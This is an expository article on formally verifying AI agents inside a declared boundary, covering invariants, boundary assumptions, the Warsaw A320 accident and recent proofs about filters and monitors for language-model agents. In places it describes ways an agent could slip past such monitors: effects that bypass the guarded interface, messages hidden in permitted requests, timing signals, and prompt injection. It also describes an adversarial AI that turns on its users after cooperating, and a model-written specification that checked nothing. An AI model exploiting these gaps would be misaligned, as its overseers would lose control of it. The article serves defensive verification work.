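# Formal verification of AI-controlled systems within a declared boundary

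## What a safety proof says about a machine in the world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property, such as that two trains never enter the same section of track, or that a program never reads memory it does not own. Engineers use it for processors, operating-system kernels, railway signalling and flight software, usually with a computer program that checks each step of the proof. Unlike a test, which covers only the runs that somebody tried, a proof covers every run that the mathematical description of the system allows, including runs nobody thought of. But the proof is about the description, and somebody still has to show that the description fits the machine.

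In an AI-controlled system, a neural network or a language model chooses some of the machine's actions. A language model by itself only produces text. Once engineers connect it to tools, meaning programs that carry out its requests, the text can move money, change a database or open a valve, and the results come back to the AI as its next input. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) argues that the AI alone is then not always the natural boundary of what engineers have to make safe. They need to verify a closed loop of AI, tools, users, other software and surroundings, because the same AI can have quite different consequences when its permissions or tools change. In a mathematical model of that loop, the controller is whatever chooses the next action, and the environment is everything that the controller acts on or that disturbs it.

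### States, steps and invariants

Modellers usually describe such a loop mathematically as a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a subset of initial states in which the system may start, and a relation that determines which states can follow which in one step. A state records everything the modeller chose to track at one moment, such as a water level, a clock, or the contents of a message queue. A run starts in an initial state and follows the relation at each step. When the next state depends on something the modeller cannot predict, such as the weather or an AI's output, the relation allows several successors, and the proof must cover all of them.

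A safety property, in the technical sense, is a claim that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs after finitely many steps, so it can be traced to a specific moment, such as when water overflows a tank. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, and proving it requires other methods. The difference matters in practice because a machine that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. Gopinath therefore asks for both an upper bound, which is a set of behaviours the system may never leave, and a lower bound, which is a set it must remain able to produce. The upper bound alone, Gopinath writes, "admits a system that refuses every useful task".

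Most safety proofs use an invariant, a condition that holds in every initial state and that every modelled step preserves. By mathematical induction, the condition then holds in every state of every run, however long, so there is no need to enumerate the runs.

Every step must preserve an invariant, even a step from a state the system never reaches. A counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step never reaches 7, but "the counter is not 7" is not an invariant in this sense, because a step leads from 5, where the condition holds, to 7, where it fails. The counter never reaches 5 either, but the condition doesn't rule 5 out. Every step does preserve "the counter is even", and "the counter is not 7" follows from it. Much of the work of verification is finding a condition like this, strong enough that every step preserves it.

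### A tank with a filter

A tank has a capacity of 100 litres. Once a minute, an AI proposes an inflow of u litres for the coming minute. A filter sits between the AI and the valve. It is a checked component that blocks actions outside a policy. Here, the filter executes the proposal if the current level plus u is at most 100, and otherwise sets the inflow to zero. Suppose the tank is at 70 litres and the AI proposes 25. The filter executes the proposal and the level rises to 95. If the AI then proposes 10, the sum is 105, so the valve stays shut and the level remains at 95.

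Let ℓ be the level. The initial states are those with ℓ between 0 and 100, and each step changes ℓ to ℓ + u if ℓ + u ≤ 100 and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The property to prove is ℓ ≤ 100, which is an invariant without any strengthening. It holds at the start by the choice of initial states. Now suppose ℓ ≤ 100 at the beginning of some minute. If the filter executes the proposal, the new level is ℓ + u, which the filter has just checked is at most 100. If the filter blocks the proposal, the level stays the same, so it is still at most 100. The level therefore never exceeds 100, whatever the AI proposes.

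The proof does not depend on the AI's training, goals or skill, which is the attraction of the design and the idea behind the verified frameworks for language-model agents. The theorem also leaves much unproven, including whether the tank ever fills. If the AI proposes 200 litres every minute, it is allowed zero each time, so a tank that starts empty stays empty and the theorem still holds.

The proof is short, but it relies on many assumptions about the world. The symbol ℓ stands for both the water in the tank and the number that the filter reads, so the proof assumes that the level reading is exact. Each step adds only u, so there must be no other inflow, such as a second pipe, rain or a hose. Each step also delivers u litres and then ends, which means that a command lasts one minute and the valve then stays shut until the filter opens it again. The proof also assumes that the tank holds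 100 litres, that it is not already overfull when the system starts, that the filter's code computes the comparison above, and that the AI can reach the valve only through the filter.

### The declared boundary

A proof's declared boundary is a written statement of the states, actions, channels, agents, timings and disturbances that the proof covers. For the tank, this statement fits in a table of nine entries, and the same entries apply to larger systems.

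| Entry | What it fixes | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | Where a run may start | Any level from 0 to 100 litres |
| Actions | What the controller can ask for, and what each request does | An inflow of u litres, or zero if the filter blocks it |
| Channels | The paths from the AI's output to the environment | One: proposal, filter, valve |
| Agents | Who or what else can change the state | Nobody |
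| Sensing | How readings relate to the true state | The reading equals the level |
| Timing | How long steps and commands last, and what delays can occur | One minute each, no delay |
| Disturbances | Changes that no agent chooses, and their largest size | None, in particular no rain |
| Property | The exact claim | The level never exceeds 100 litres |
| Trusted base | Components and definitions that the proof relies on without proving them | Gauge, valve, the computer that runs the filter, the proof checker |

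Each entry contains one or more boundary assumptions, which are conditions that must hold in the world before anyone can claim the proved property for the real tank. An assumption still applies if the modeller leaves its entry blank. For example, a modeller who never considers other agents writes a transition system that contains none.

The entry for channels assumes effect exclusivity, which means that every external effect the AI can cause passes through the verified interface. A path from the AI to a harmful effect may run through software, devices and people. A cut is a set of guarded interfaces through which all such paths are assumed to pass. The tank's cut has a single member, the valve command that the filter guards. Proof can establish that each guard works, but whether the guarded interfaces really form a cut is a claim about the world. If the AI can also e-mail the caretaker, for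 example, it has a path outside the cut.

Gopinath states that a certificate establishes only the properties that the specification expresses, under the stated assumptions. Gopinath's own construction is a hierarchy of components in which a parent must approve its children's joint steps, with a machine-checked proof in the proof language Lean. Gopinath notes that anyone who builds the system would still have to prove that the running implementation, its external effects and the mathematical model correspond.

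### From the model to the machine

A general form for the step from model to machine comes from Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of cyber-physical systems, meaning machines such as cars and drones in which software controls something physical. They distinguish the real system w, the environment e that it meets in operation, the mathematical model m, and the offline artifacts x that went into the design, such as training data or calibration logs. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of m and x, and an engineer can establish it without leaving the desk. An operational guarantee G is a property of w and e. An assumption A is a condition on all four together. With ⊨ for "satisfies", their rule is:

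(m, x) ⊨ Ĝ and (w, e, m, x) ⊨ A ⇒ (w, e) ⊨ G

For the tank, m is the transition system and Ĝ is the theorem that ℓ ≤ 100. The real system is a steel vessel with a gauge and a valve, its environment is the yard where it stands, and x might be the gauge's calibration log. A is the conjunction of the exact reading, the absence of other inflow, the one-minute command and the more routine conditions, and G is the property that the yard stays dry.

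Li and colleagues require an assumption to be falsifiable as well as satisfiable, so "the environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify. Their example of one that does is the absence of distribution shift, meaning that the data the machine receives in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the data engineers used to train and calibrate the model. Engineers can test this assumption, and when it fails, they can no longer trust the stated confidence of a monitor that depends on it.

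If the list of assumptions in A omits a necessary condition, the machine can do what the theorem excludes even when every listed assumption is true. The rule's usefulness therefore depends on how complete such lists are in practice.

Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 to find out what published proofs assume: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which is the checking of systems in operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and gave each one or more tags. The assumptions received 637 tags, of which 53.8% concern modelling. As shares of all assumption tags, the modelling tags cover properties of the chosen mathematical abstraction (35.5%, the largest single tag), the fidelity of the model to the machine (14.3%) and everything specific to neural networks (about 4%). External constraints, which include other agents, human behaviour,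 faults and ready-made components such as simulators, account for 19.0%. Physical conditions, including initial states and timing, account for 18.7%, and sensing and perception together for 8.5%.

Safety is the most common kind of guarantee in the corpus, accounting for 27% of the guarantee tags. A controller proved safe can still do harm if it misses an obstacle or acts on a stale reading. Yet perception assumptions make up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for performance or feasibility guarantees. One control paper in the survey sets a good example by proving safety only for sensors that lose at most k measurements in any window of length m, so a sensor's buyer knows what to check.

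Papers with a neural network in the control loop also usually fold it into the general mathematical model, for instance as a smooth function. The few explicit assumptions about the network tend to be training-time properties such as a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If such a system then fails, it is hard to tell whether anyone had examined the network's properties. Many safety and robustness guarantees hold only for runs that start in a declared region, and a careless reader will assume they hold from any initial state.

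These numbers are shares of tags, which are not quite the same as shares of assumptions. Li and colleagues concede that the abstraction tag is broad enough that it may include conditions on sensing or timing. They also excluded the fields of security, real-time scheduling and human interaction, which partly explains the low counts for faults, timing and human behaviour. Page limits may also have kept papers from reporting assumptions that engineers did check on the actual machine. Still, half the tags concern the model's abstraction and fidelity, while about a twelfth concern the sensors and perception that connect it to the world. The low share for sensors and perception seems more likely to result from under-reporting than from unusually reliable sensors.

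### Specification and domain knowledge

Software engineers had a version of the same rule a generation earlier. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed it in the 1990s, most fully in a 1997 paper called "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Zave describes its message as being that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page preserves their definitions. A requirement R expresses what the customer wants from the project, as a property of the environment. Domain knowledge D describes the environment as it would be without the machine, or in spite of it. A specification S is a property that programmers can implement directly, and Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the test for it: an implementer can build the machine from S with no further knowledge of the environment. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023),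 in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of course slides, write the relation as

D, S ⊢ R

which means that the requirement follows from the domain knowledge and the specification together.

Their example is a city park that charges a dollar for entry. The requirement is that nobody gets in without paying. The specification is that the turnstile unlocks when the number of coins inserted exceeds the number of times it has turned. The requirement does not follow from this specification alone. It also depends on a fence too high to jump and too deep to burrow under, so that the turnstile is the only way in, and on a power supply that never fails and a coin box that never fills up.

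The safety of a traffic light also depends on assumptions, including some about people. The light never shows green in two crossing directions, but this prevents collisions only if drivers obey the light and their brakes work. Godfrey and colleagues suggest ways to avoid relying on drivers' obedience, such as steel walls that pop up on red or lights that control the cars by radio. Both still depend on working hardware and on power. Engineering can replace an assumption with a more dependable one, but it cannot remove every assumption.

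The two formulas put the assumption in different places. Li and colleagues keep it outside the proof, where it connects the finished theorem to the machine. Zave and Jackson make it a premise, which has a practical advantage because a derivation that needs "no other inflow" cannot be completed until somebody writes that assumption down. A gap between the proof and the physical system remains, because every basic formal term about the environment needs what Zave and Jackson call a designation, an informal description of what the term refers to, and no proof checker can confirm that a variable called "level" refers to the water.

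In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde describes a case where a correct derivation rests on a false premise. Software in a car releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up when and only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioning starts, the engine speeds up, and the software releases the brake though nobody intends to drive. Van Lamsweerde proposes negating each questionable assumption and searching for circumstances that would make the negation true. The search can be systematic, but its results depend on what the searchers know about cars and the conditions they run in.

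### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

The best-known example of a false domain assumption comes from the landing of Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, described in the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). Three systems slow the aircraft after touchdown. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, extend only if both main landing gears carry enough weight to compress their shock absorbers (at least 6,300 kg each), or if the wheels on both turn faster than 72 knots. The engines' thrust reversers work only if the shock absorbers on both gears are compressed. The wheel brakes work only after the wheels have spun up. The crew cannot override the conditions on the spoilers and reversers. The computer does not observe directly whether the aircraft has landed, so it relies on these conditions instead.

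The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and kept their approach speed about 20 knots above normal as a reserve. Ladkin's notes in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explain that if the expected loss of airspeed never comes, the aircraft arrives too fast and its wings keep producing lift. A tailwind of 18 knots at touchdown, against an operational limit of 10, added to the speed over the ground. The pilot had banked to counter a crosswind, so the right gear touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the recorders showed the right gear on the ground and, after three seconds, the nose gear as well. The spoilers and reversers stayed shut because neither condition held on both main gears. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched. The runway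 was wet and the tyres aquaplaned. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One of the six crew and one of the 64 passengers died.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the specification was that spoilers and reversers open only under the stated conditions, and they complied. The domain knowledge was that the conditions hold exactly when the aircraft has landed, which combines two claims. Protection against spoilers opening in flight depends on the first, that an aircraft meeting the conditions is on the ground, and nothing at Warsaw contradicted it. Prompt braking depends on the second, that an aircraft on the ground meets the conditions, which was false for nine seconds.

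Van Lamsweerde, who takes the example from Jackson, gives the false assumption as "the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway", which fails when the plane aquaplanes. But according to the accident report, the uncompressed left strut delayed the reversers, and the left gear also delayed the spoilers. The water mostly lengthened the run that followed.

The Commission also put the crew's decisions first among the causes. The crew had not reacted to the tailwind, and they continued the landing when they could still have gone around. The Commission treated the aircraft's design features, and a manual with too little on landing distances, as influences on what the crew did. The report doesn't mention any formal proof of the braking logic, so Warsaw is evidence of how domain assumptions fail but not of how verified systems fail. One recommendation asked the manufacturer to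 examine an emergency way to use the spoilers and reversers that would bypass the logic. Such a bypass might have helped that evening, but it would also make it possible to deploy them in flight, which the existing logic prevents.

### What a voided guarantee is

When a boundary assumption turns out to be false, the guarantee that depended on it is void. The proof that the model satisfies Ĝ is still valid, because it is a mathematical result about the model. But the rule of Li and colleagues requires a true assumption as well as a true theorem, so without the assumption it yields no conclusion about the machine.

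A machine can still be safe when an assumption of its safety proof is false. For example, a gauge that reads two litres too high violates the assumption of an exact reading, but the tank is, if anything, further from overflowing. The proof no longer guarantees safety, so engineers have to use other evidence or a new proof to determine whether the machine is safe.

A false boundary assumption differs from an error in the proof, which means the abstract guarantee was never established. It also differs from a correct proof of the wrong property, as when the tank's owner actually cared about the temperature of the water. A careful reader can find a faulty step on paper, and can find the wrong property by comparing the specification with what the owner wanted. Finding a false boundary assumption requires inspecting the gauge, the pipes and the valve, because the proof is the same whether or not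 the assumption is true.

A false assumption voids only the guarantees whose proofs use it. If the valve sticks open past its minute, the theorem about the water level no longer applies to the tank. A theorem that the filter never forwards a command larger than 100 minus its reading still applies, because its proof depends only on the filter's code and the computer that runs it. This second theorem is a much weaker claim about the yard, but it requires far fewer assumptions.

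## Proofs that hold for any action the AI proposes

In 2026, several research groups applied the idea behind the tank's filter to language-model agents. They prove what they can about the ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions, but nothing about the model itself, whose behaviour comes from training and has no specification to check it against.

Moon and Varshney (2026) give the fullest account of the strategy in *Containment Verification*. They compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control fails, whatever the reason. They verify the agent framework, the program that calls the language model, reads its answer, runs the tool specified in the answer and returns the result. A framework is conventional code, so engineers can specify it and prove things about it in the usual way.

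### The AI as an arbitrary choice

Moon and Varshney use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer states what each procedure requires and guarantees, and the verifier accepts the program only if it can prove that the code meets those conditions. The AI appears in the program as a procedure that has no body and returns a value of type Action. The verifier has no other information about this value, so a proof about the code that receives it must hold for every value of that type.

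The proof treats the AI's choice of action as arbitrary, a technique verification researchers call havoc. Unlike a random choice, an arbitrary one has no probabilities, so the proof must cover a damaging action as fully as any other, however rare it might be in practice. The proof must also cover every sequence of actions, including those of an AI that cooperates for a thousand steps and then turns against its users, or one that obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page (prompt injection).

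### Two transition systems

The proof compares two labeled transition systems. The notation s —a/e→ s′ means that in state s, the AI issues action a, the framework emits boundary event e, and the system moves to state s′. A boundary event represents, in the formal model, what the framework does to the outside world in that step, such as reading a particular file. If the framework refuses an action, it emits a no-effect event.

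Moon and Varshney require every action to have at least one step from every state. Without this condition, a modeller could give a dangerous action no steps, and the theorem would hold only because the model contained no run in which the AI tried that action.

The concrete system describes what the framework's main loop does, including its bookkeeping. The abstract system is a shorter description of permitted behaviour that is easier to read and to prove safe. Both have the same set of actions. A hat marks the abstract side, as in the guarantee Ĝ, so the concrete system has states s and events e, and the abstract system has states ŝ and events ê. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is a condition on a single step, and its abstract version is Π̂.

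For example, an agent may be allowed to read files only in the /work folder. The abstract state is the list of files read so far. The concrete state also contains a step counter, a history and the agent's current position in its workflow. If the AI requests /work/report.txt, both systems emit a read event and add the file to the list. If it requests /home/letter.txt, both emit a no-effect event and leave the list unchanged.

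To connect the systems, the verifier needs a relation ∼ between abstract and concrete states and a relation ≈ between their events. In the example, ŝ ∼ s means that both states contain the same list of files, and ê ≈ e means that both events are reads of the same file or both are no-effect events. The concrete system refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

- (R1) Initial states: ŝ₀ ∼ s₀.
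- (R2) Step simulation: whenever ŝ ∼ s and the concrete system has a step s —a/e→ s′, the abstract system has a step ŝ —a/ê→ ŝ′ with the same action a, such that ŝ′ ∼ s′ and ê ≈ e.
- (R3) Safety preservation: for every such pair of steps, if Π̂(ŝ, a, ê, ŝ′) holds, then Π(s, a, e, s′) holds.

A bug in the framework, such as a loop that omits the folder check, would violate step simulation. The concrete system would have a step that reads /home/letter.txt, while the abstract system would have only a no-effect step for the same action, and the two events do not match. Loosening ≈ so that the forbidden read matches the no-effect event would violate safety preservation, because the abstract step would satisfy its policy and the concrete step would not.

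### The soundness theorem

The theorem has two premises. The first, abstract safety, is that every step of every run of the abstract system satisfies Π̂, for any sequence of actions. The second is that the concrete system refines the abstract one. If both hold, every step of every run of the concrete system satisfies Π, whatever rule selects the actions. The rule can be any function from the history so far to an action. For an AI that makes random choices, Moon and Varshney fix one outcome of all those choices and apply the theorem to it.

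The proof takes an arbitrary concrete run, with states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, and builds an abstract run beside it.

1. By R1, the two initial states are related, so the abstract run can start at ŝ₀.
2. Suppose the abstract run has reached a state ŝᵢ with ŝᵢ ∼ sᵢ. The concrete run takes its next step with action aᵢ. By R2, the abstract system has a step with the same action that leads to a related state and emits a related event. Add that step to the abstract run. By induction, the construction continues for as long as the concrete run does.
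3. The abstract run uses exactly the AI's actions, each of which belongs to the action type. Abstract safety covers all such runs, so every abstract step satisfies Π̂.
4. By R3, every concrete step then satisfies Π.

The argument uses only one fact about the AI, that each aᵢ belongs to the type Action. Dafny checks abstract safety separately, by the same kind of induction used for the tank. In practice, step simulation is harder to prove and usually needs an invariant about the concrete system's bookkeeping, for instance that the length of the history matches the step counter.

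### From events to effects

An event is only an item in a model, so Moon and Varshney add a corollary to cover effects on real files and money. It assumes effect exclusivity, which means that each externally visible effect of the running system is represented by a concrete event. Under that assumption, every such effect satisfies the policy.

Their version of the assumption requires every effect available to the agent to pass through the typed interface and to have an event in the model. A plug-in that opens files without going through the interface fails the first requirement, even if the model has an event for reading files. An e-mail tool for which the modeller wrote no event fails the second. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the theorem is Ĝ, effect exclusivity belongs to the assumption A, and the corollary is the operational guarantee G.

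Moon and Varshney name three ways a deployed system could still fail. The refinement proof might not go through, a real effect might bypass the modelled events (an effect-faithfulness gap), or the policy might not capture what its owners wanted (a property-completeness gap). Dafny detects only the failed proof, and it does so before anyone relies on the system. Neither gap affects the proofs, so somebody has to check the running system for bypasses and the policy for missing rules.

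The concrete system is also a model. It leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware, and no proof connects it to the running program at those levels. The trusted base includes the verifier, the translator that turns the verified Dafny code into Python, and the small piece of code that turns the AI's text into a value of type Action.

Effect exclusivity is a claim that no other path exists, which is hard to check directly. *Proof of Execution* (2026) derives its strongest deployment assumption, that the log of actions is complete, from a design rule called effector-exclusive credentialing, under which only the component that carries out actions holds the passwords and keys for doing so. An auditor can then check a list of credentials, which is easier than searching for every possible path.

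Interfaces are sometimes incomplete, even in experiments. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which three tools for placing records produced a restricted effect without going through the spatial check that should have governed it.

Moon and Varshney argue that the match between model and running code does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. That is true of the code, but a more capable AI is also more likely to come across an existing mismatch, so the corollary depends more on capability than the theorem does.

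### Narrow actions and general commands

How informative the theorem is depends on the action type. Suppose the type contains only three actions: read a file in the workspace, add a line to a log, and stop. Under effect exclusivity, the agent cannot make a bank transfer because no action represents one, even though the policy never mentions banks.

A fourth action could run any command in a shell, the program through which a user can start any other program on a computer. Its event would be "ran command c". The verified loop can guarantee that c is text, or that it appears on a list, but not what the command does, because that depends on installed programs, files and the network, which the model doesn't include. Moon and Varshney write that such an action "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". A short list of allowed tools has the same weakness if one of the tools is a shell.

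A filter cannot determine what every command would do by reading it. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, derive this from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computation ever finishes. A tool could simulate a computation and attempt a forbidden effect exactly when the computation finishes. An algorithm that could decide for every tool whether it ever attempts a forbidden effect would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. As a result, a checker that accepts no harmful tools must reject some harmless ones.

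In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have an agent write small programs in a restricted form of the language Scala 3. A capability is a value that gives access to something, such as an open file or a network connection. The compiler records in the type of each piece of code which capabilities it can use. Secret text arrives in a wrapper that accepts only functions that use no capabilities. The agent can compute with the text or have a separate language model summarise it, but a program that would write it to an ordinary file does not compile. In their experiments, agents wrote such code with no significant loss in task performance.

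This gives the agent far more freedom than a list of three actions does, but it requires a larger trusted base, which includes the Scala compiler, the runtime and the library of capabilities. The design also needs capability completeness, which is Odersky and colleagues' term for the requirement that capabilities regulate every safety-relevant effect except those that the runtime can contain. This is the same requirement as effect exclusivity, with a programming language in place of the verified loop.

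### The PocketFlow verification

Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow workflow is a graph. Each node does one job and then emits a label, and the runtime follows the edge with that label to the next node. Moon and Varshney gave it an interface with four action types and a policy that yields three invariants:

- Every recorded file path starts with the name of the workspace folder.
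- Every recorded tool call is on a list of allowed tools.
- The step counter never exceeds a fixed maximum.

The invariants are about the record the loop keeps. The condition on paths, for example, compares text, so concluding where a file lies on the disk also requires an assumption about how the operating system interprets path names.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. A model given the code may write a specification that merely redescribes it, which the code would satisfy trivially. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney gave the step that derives the safety property a description of the interface and a template for the property, but not the implementation. A later step had access to the implementation but could not weaken the property.

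The pipeline also runs three quality checks before the final verification. The Dafny text has to parse and type-check within thirty seconds. Verification has to fail when the pipeline strips the invariant down to almost nothing and empties the proofs, and again when a language model inserts a plausible modelling mistake. These last two checks are meant to catch specifications so weak that almost any proof would pass.

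Moon and Varshney tested two workflows, an agent that reads files and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. They ran each with and without the barrier, for four runs in total. Every path through the workflows passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds per path. Writing the proofs took far more computation, at 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). Moon and Varshney then fed the compiled Python a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This last test is weak evidence of effect exclusivity, since an effect that bypassed the loop would not appear in the record.

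One of the accepted proofs was for a safety property that did not restrict which documents the agent read. In the document workflow, the action that needs guarding is reading a document, which the agent may do only if the document is on an allowed list. The template, however, had fields only for tool calls and allowed tools. With the barrier in place, the language model used the tool-call field for documents, so "every tool call is on the list" meant "every document is on the list". Without the barrier, the model had access to code that distinguished documents from tool calls, and it left the list of tool calls unchanged at every step. That list was therefore empty in every reachable state, which made "every tool call is on the allowed list" vacuously true.

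This specification passed all three quality checks. Those checks deliberately damage the part of the proof that connects the two transition systems, but the fault was in a safety condition that the proof establishes at the end. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that every safety condition applies to something in at least one reachable state. Four runs on two workflows are too few to show how common the fault is, but they do show that a specification can be verified and pass sensible automatic checks even when one of its properties constrains nothing. Even the better version depends on the reader knowing that "tool calls" now refers to documents, a link that Zave and Jackson call a designation.

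*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes a protocol in which one AI writes a condition in Dafny and another writes the code from its own reading of the same document, without seeing the condition. If the code passes verification, the protocol treats this as only apparent agreement and tests it with deliberate mutations.

A policy can also restrict an agent's actions and still allow ones it was meant to prevent. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a checker in Lean that examines each tool call before it runs. In their example, an agent must send the public parts of a confidential report to Alice, once. Their original policy required the text to carry the label "public", the address to come from a designated directory, and the number of sends to be at most one. This still allowed the agent to send Alice unrelated public text. They added a rule that the text must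 come from the tool that removes confidential fields, but an attacker's text could pass through that tool too. A rule about the tool's input closed this gap. The checker enforced each version of the policy as written but, as Shivakumar and colleagues point out, it cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy.

The proofs are still useful. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) verified a small component that admits or blocks agents' actions, and found two real defects that testing had missed.

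### Contracts for agents that test security

David and colleagues write policies for agents that look for security holes in websites. Such an agent has to attack, but only the client's systems and only by agreed methods. Its contract sorts effects into network requests, file operations and program executions. The monitor admits an event only if it passes five tests:

- The target is in scope.
- The contract allows this kind of effect.
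- The contract does not explicitly forbid it.
- The budget is sufficient: for each resource r, such as the number of requests, the cost of the new event plus the cost of all events admitted so far is at most B(r).
- Every disclosure that the event declares goes to an authorised recipient.

In the running example, the client permits up to 10,000 GET and HEAD requests (which ask a server for a page or its description) to subdomains of example.com. The agent requests a page within this scope, and the server redirects it to admin.example-corp.com. That address is out of scope, so the monitor blocks the request that would follow the redirect, whether the agent was careless or a hidden instruction on the page had taken it over.

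Let P be any finite sequence of proposed events, C the contract, and Run(P) the sequence of events the monitor admits. The soundness theorem is that Run(P) satisfies C. The proof is by induction on the length of P. The empty sequence satisfies C. When the next event arrives, the monitor either drops it, leaving the admitted sequence unchanged, or admits it because it passes the five tests against the events already admitted. Those tests are exactly what C requires of each new event, so the admitted sequence still satisfies C.

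David and colleagues' proof is much shorter than Moon and Varshney's because its theorem defines the monitor as the function that applies the five tests. Moon and Varshney prove that an executable program matches their model and then compile it. David and colleagues do not verify an executable monitor, so the deployment must supply one, and that implementation is part of their trusted base.

David and colleagues are unusually careful to mark every statement that Lean has checked and to state what the rest depends on. Their Effect Observability Assumption is that the monitor sees every effect of the modelled kinds before it happens. They also list three obligations for whoever deploys the system. Each real effect must produce a correct event. Each event must reach the monitor before execution, and a denied event must not run. The declared disclosures must include every disclosure that the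 deployment has chosen to model. Lean checks none of these. The result a client would care about is the corollary that real effects obey the contract whatever the agent does, and it isn't marked as checked by Lean either.

The obligations affect where the monitor goes, because a set of interfaces that forms a cut for one property may be inadequate for another. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can detect that the agent is contacting a server, but encryption hides whether the request is a GET or a POST (the type that submits data). A contract that permits only GET therefore needs a monitor placed before encryption, such as a wrapper around the agent's web tool.

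### Checking the result of an action

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) applies the strategy to several agents that share a state. Suppose a system has a budget of $100,000, and one agent may spend $45,000 while another may spend $60,000. Each purchase is within budget by itself, but if both agents check the budget and then spend at the same moment, the total is $105,000.

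In Sterling's design, the agents can only propose actions. A central component, the meta-agent, takes one proposal at a time, computes the resulting state, and checks every invariant against it. If all of them hold, the new state replaces the old one. Otherwise the old state remains, and the meta-agent logs the reason. In the budget example, the meta-agent accepts whichever purchase comes first and rejects the other.

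The theorem covers every "oracle trace", a sequence that contains all the language models' answers, all the tools' outputs and the order of the agents' turns. In the induction, each step either leaves the shared state unchanged, so the invariants still hold, or installs a new state that has just passed every test. Because the tests check the new state itself, the invariants hold even if the code that computes it has a bug.

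However, the budget invariant covers only the spending recorded in the shared state. Sterling leaves it to the surrounding software to record outside events faithfully. Because real software has bugs, Sterling also recommends a separate layer that monitors for the behaviour that the theorem rules out.

Both of Sterling's applications, billing for drug tests and disclosing security vulnerabilities, include a human who decides on the proposals that the meta-agent forwards. This person has the authority to install a state that breaks the invariants, so the extended theorem assumes that every human decision preserves them. The declared boundary therefore includes a person and an assumption about what that person will do. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix that contains the proofs. Sterling checked the proofs by reading them and caught errors in earlier versions, so they have had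 less scrutiny than the proofs in Dafny and Lean, although the central induction is short enough for a reader to follow.

### Properties outside the policy

Moon and Varshney restrict their method to what they call boundary-enforceable properties, which are conditions on the action, its arguments, the event and the state. Truthfulness is not such a property. Suppose a policy allows an agent to send one report to Alice. A true report and a false one can have the same recipient, label and cost, in which case the policy would allow either. Adding the full text to the event would not help unless someone could also write a formal condition that distinguishes true reports from false ones. The same goes for deception and manipulation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) extends the point to ordinary instructions such as not sharing sensitive data, because what counts as "sensitive" or "harmful"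 depends on context in ways that formal policy languages cannot express.

Information can also leak through features of an action that the formal model omits. David and colleagues leave out messages hidden in the content of a permitted request and signals in the timing of requests. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs about such leaks. The proofs cover every behaviour of the language model within a stated threat model, but they too apply only to a runtime that meets seven deployment assumptions.

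Designers often respond by sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer. The checker by Shivakumar and colleagues lets a reviewer approve one exact message for a single use. It then guarantees that the message Alice receives is the one the reviewer approved. The proof does not cover whether the reviewer was right to approve it.

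## Risk bounds computed from logs

An environment may respond differently to the same call. A deletion may fail, and a command may act on the wrong folder. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter that excludes every action with any chance of eventual harm may block most actions. A weaker alternative is to guarantee that the probability of harm during a task stays below a stated limit. To prove that, engineers need to know how likely each response is.

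*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses logs of an agent's past runs to estimate how often each situation follows another. Its monitor intervenes when the predicted chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. It is the only study in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) that treats safety as a probability. But the estimated frequencies depend on both the AI's behavior and the environment's responses, so they may no longer apply once the AI is replaced.

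In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) estimate only the environment's responses and take the worst case over everything the AI might choose. This gives a certificate, a bound on the probability of harm that holds for every controller behind the same filter.

### From a transcript to a Markov chain

A transcript contains every prompt, call and reply so far, and it grows without limit. Baheri and Wei replace it with a few true-or-false facts that engineers choose for the application. In their file-system test, the facts are whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. The 16 combinations of these facts are the states. The actions are six types of tool call, including HALT, which hands control to a human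 and ends the task.

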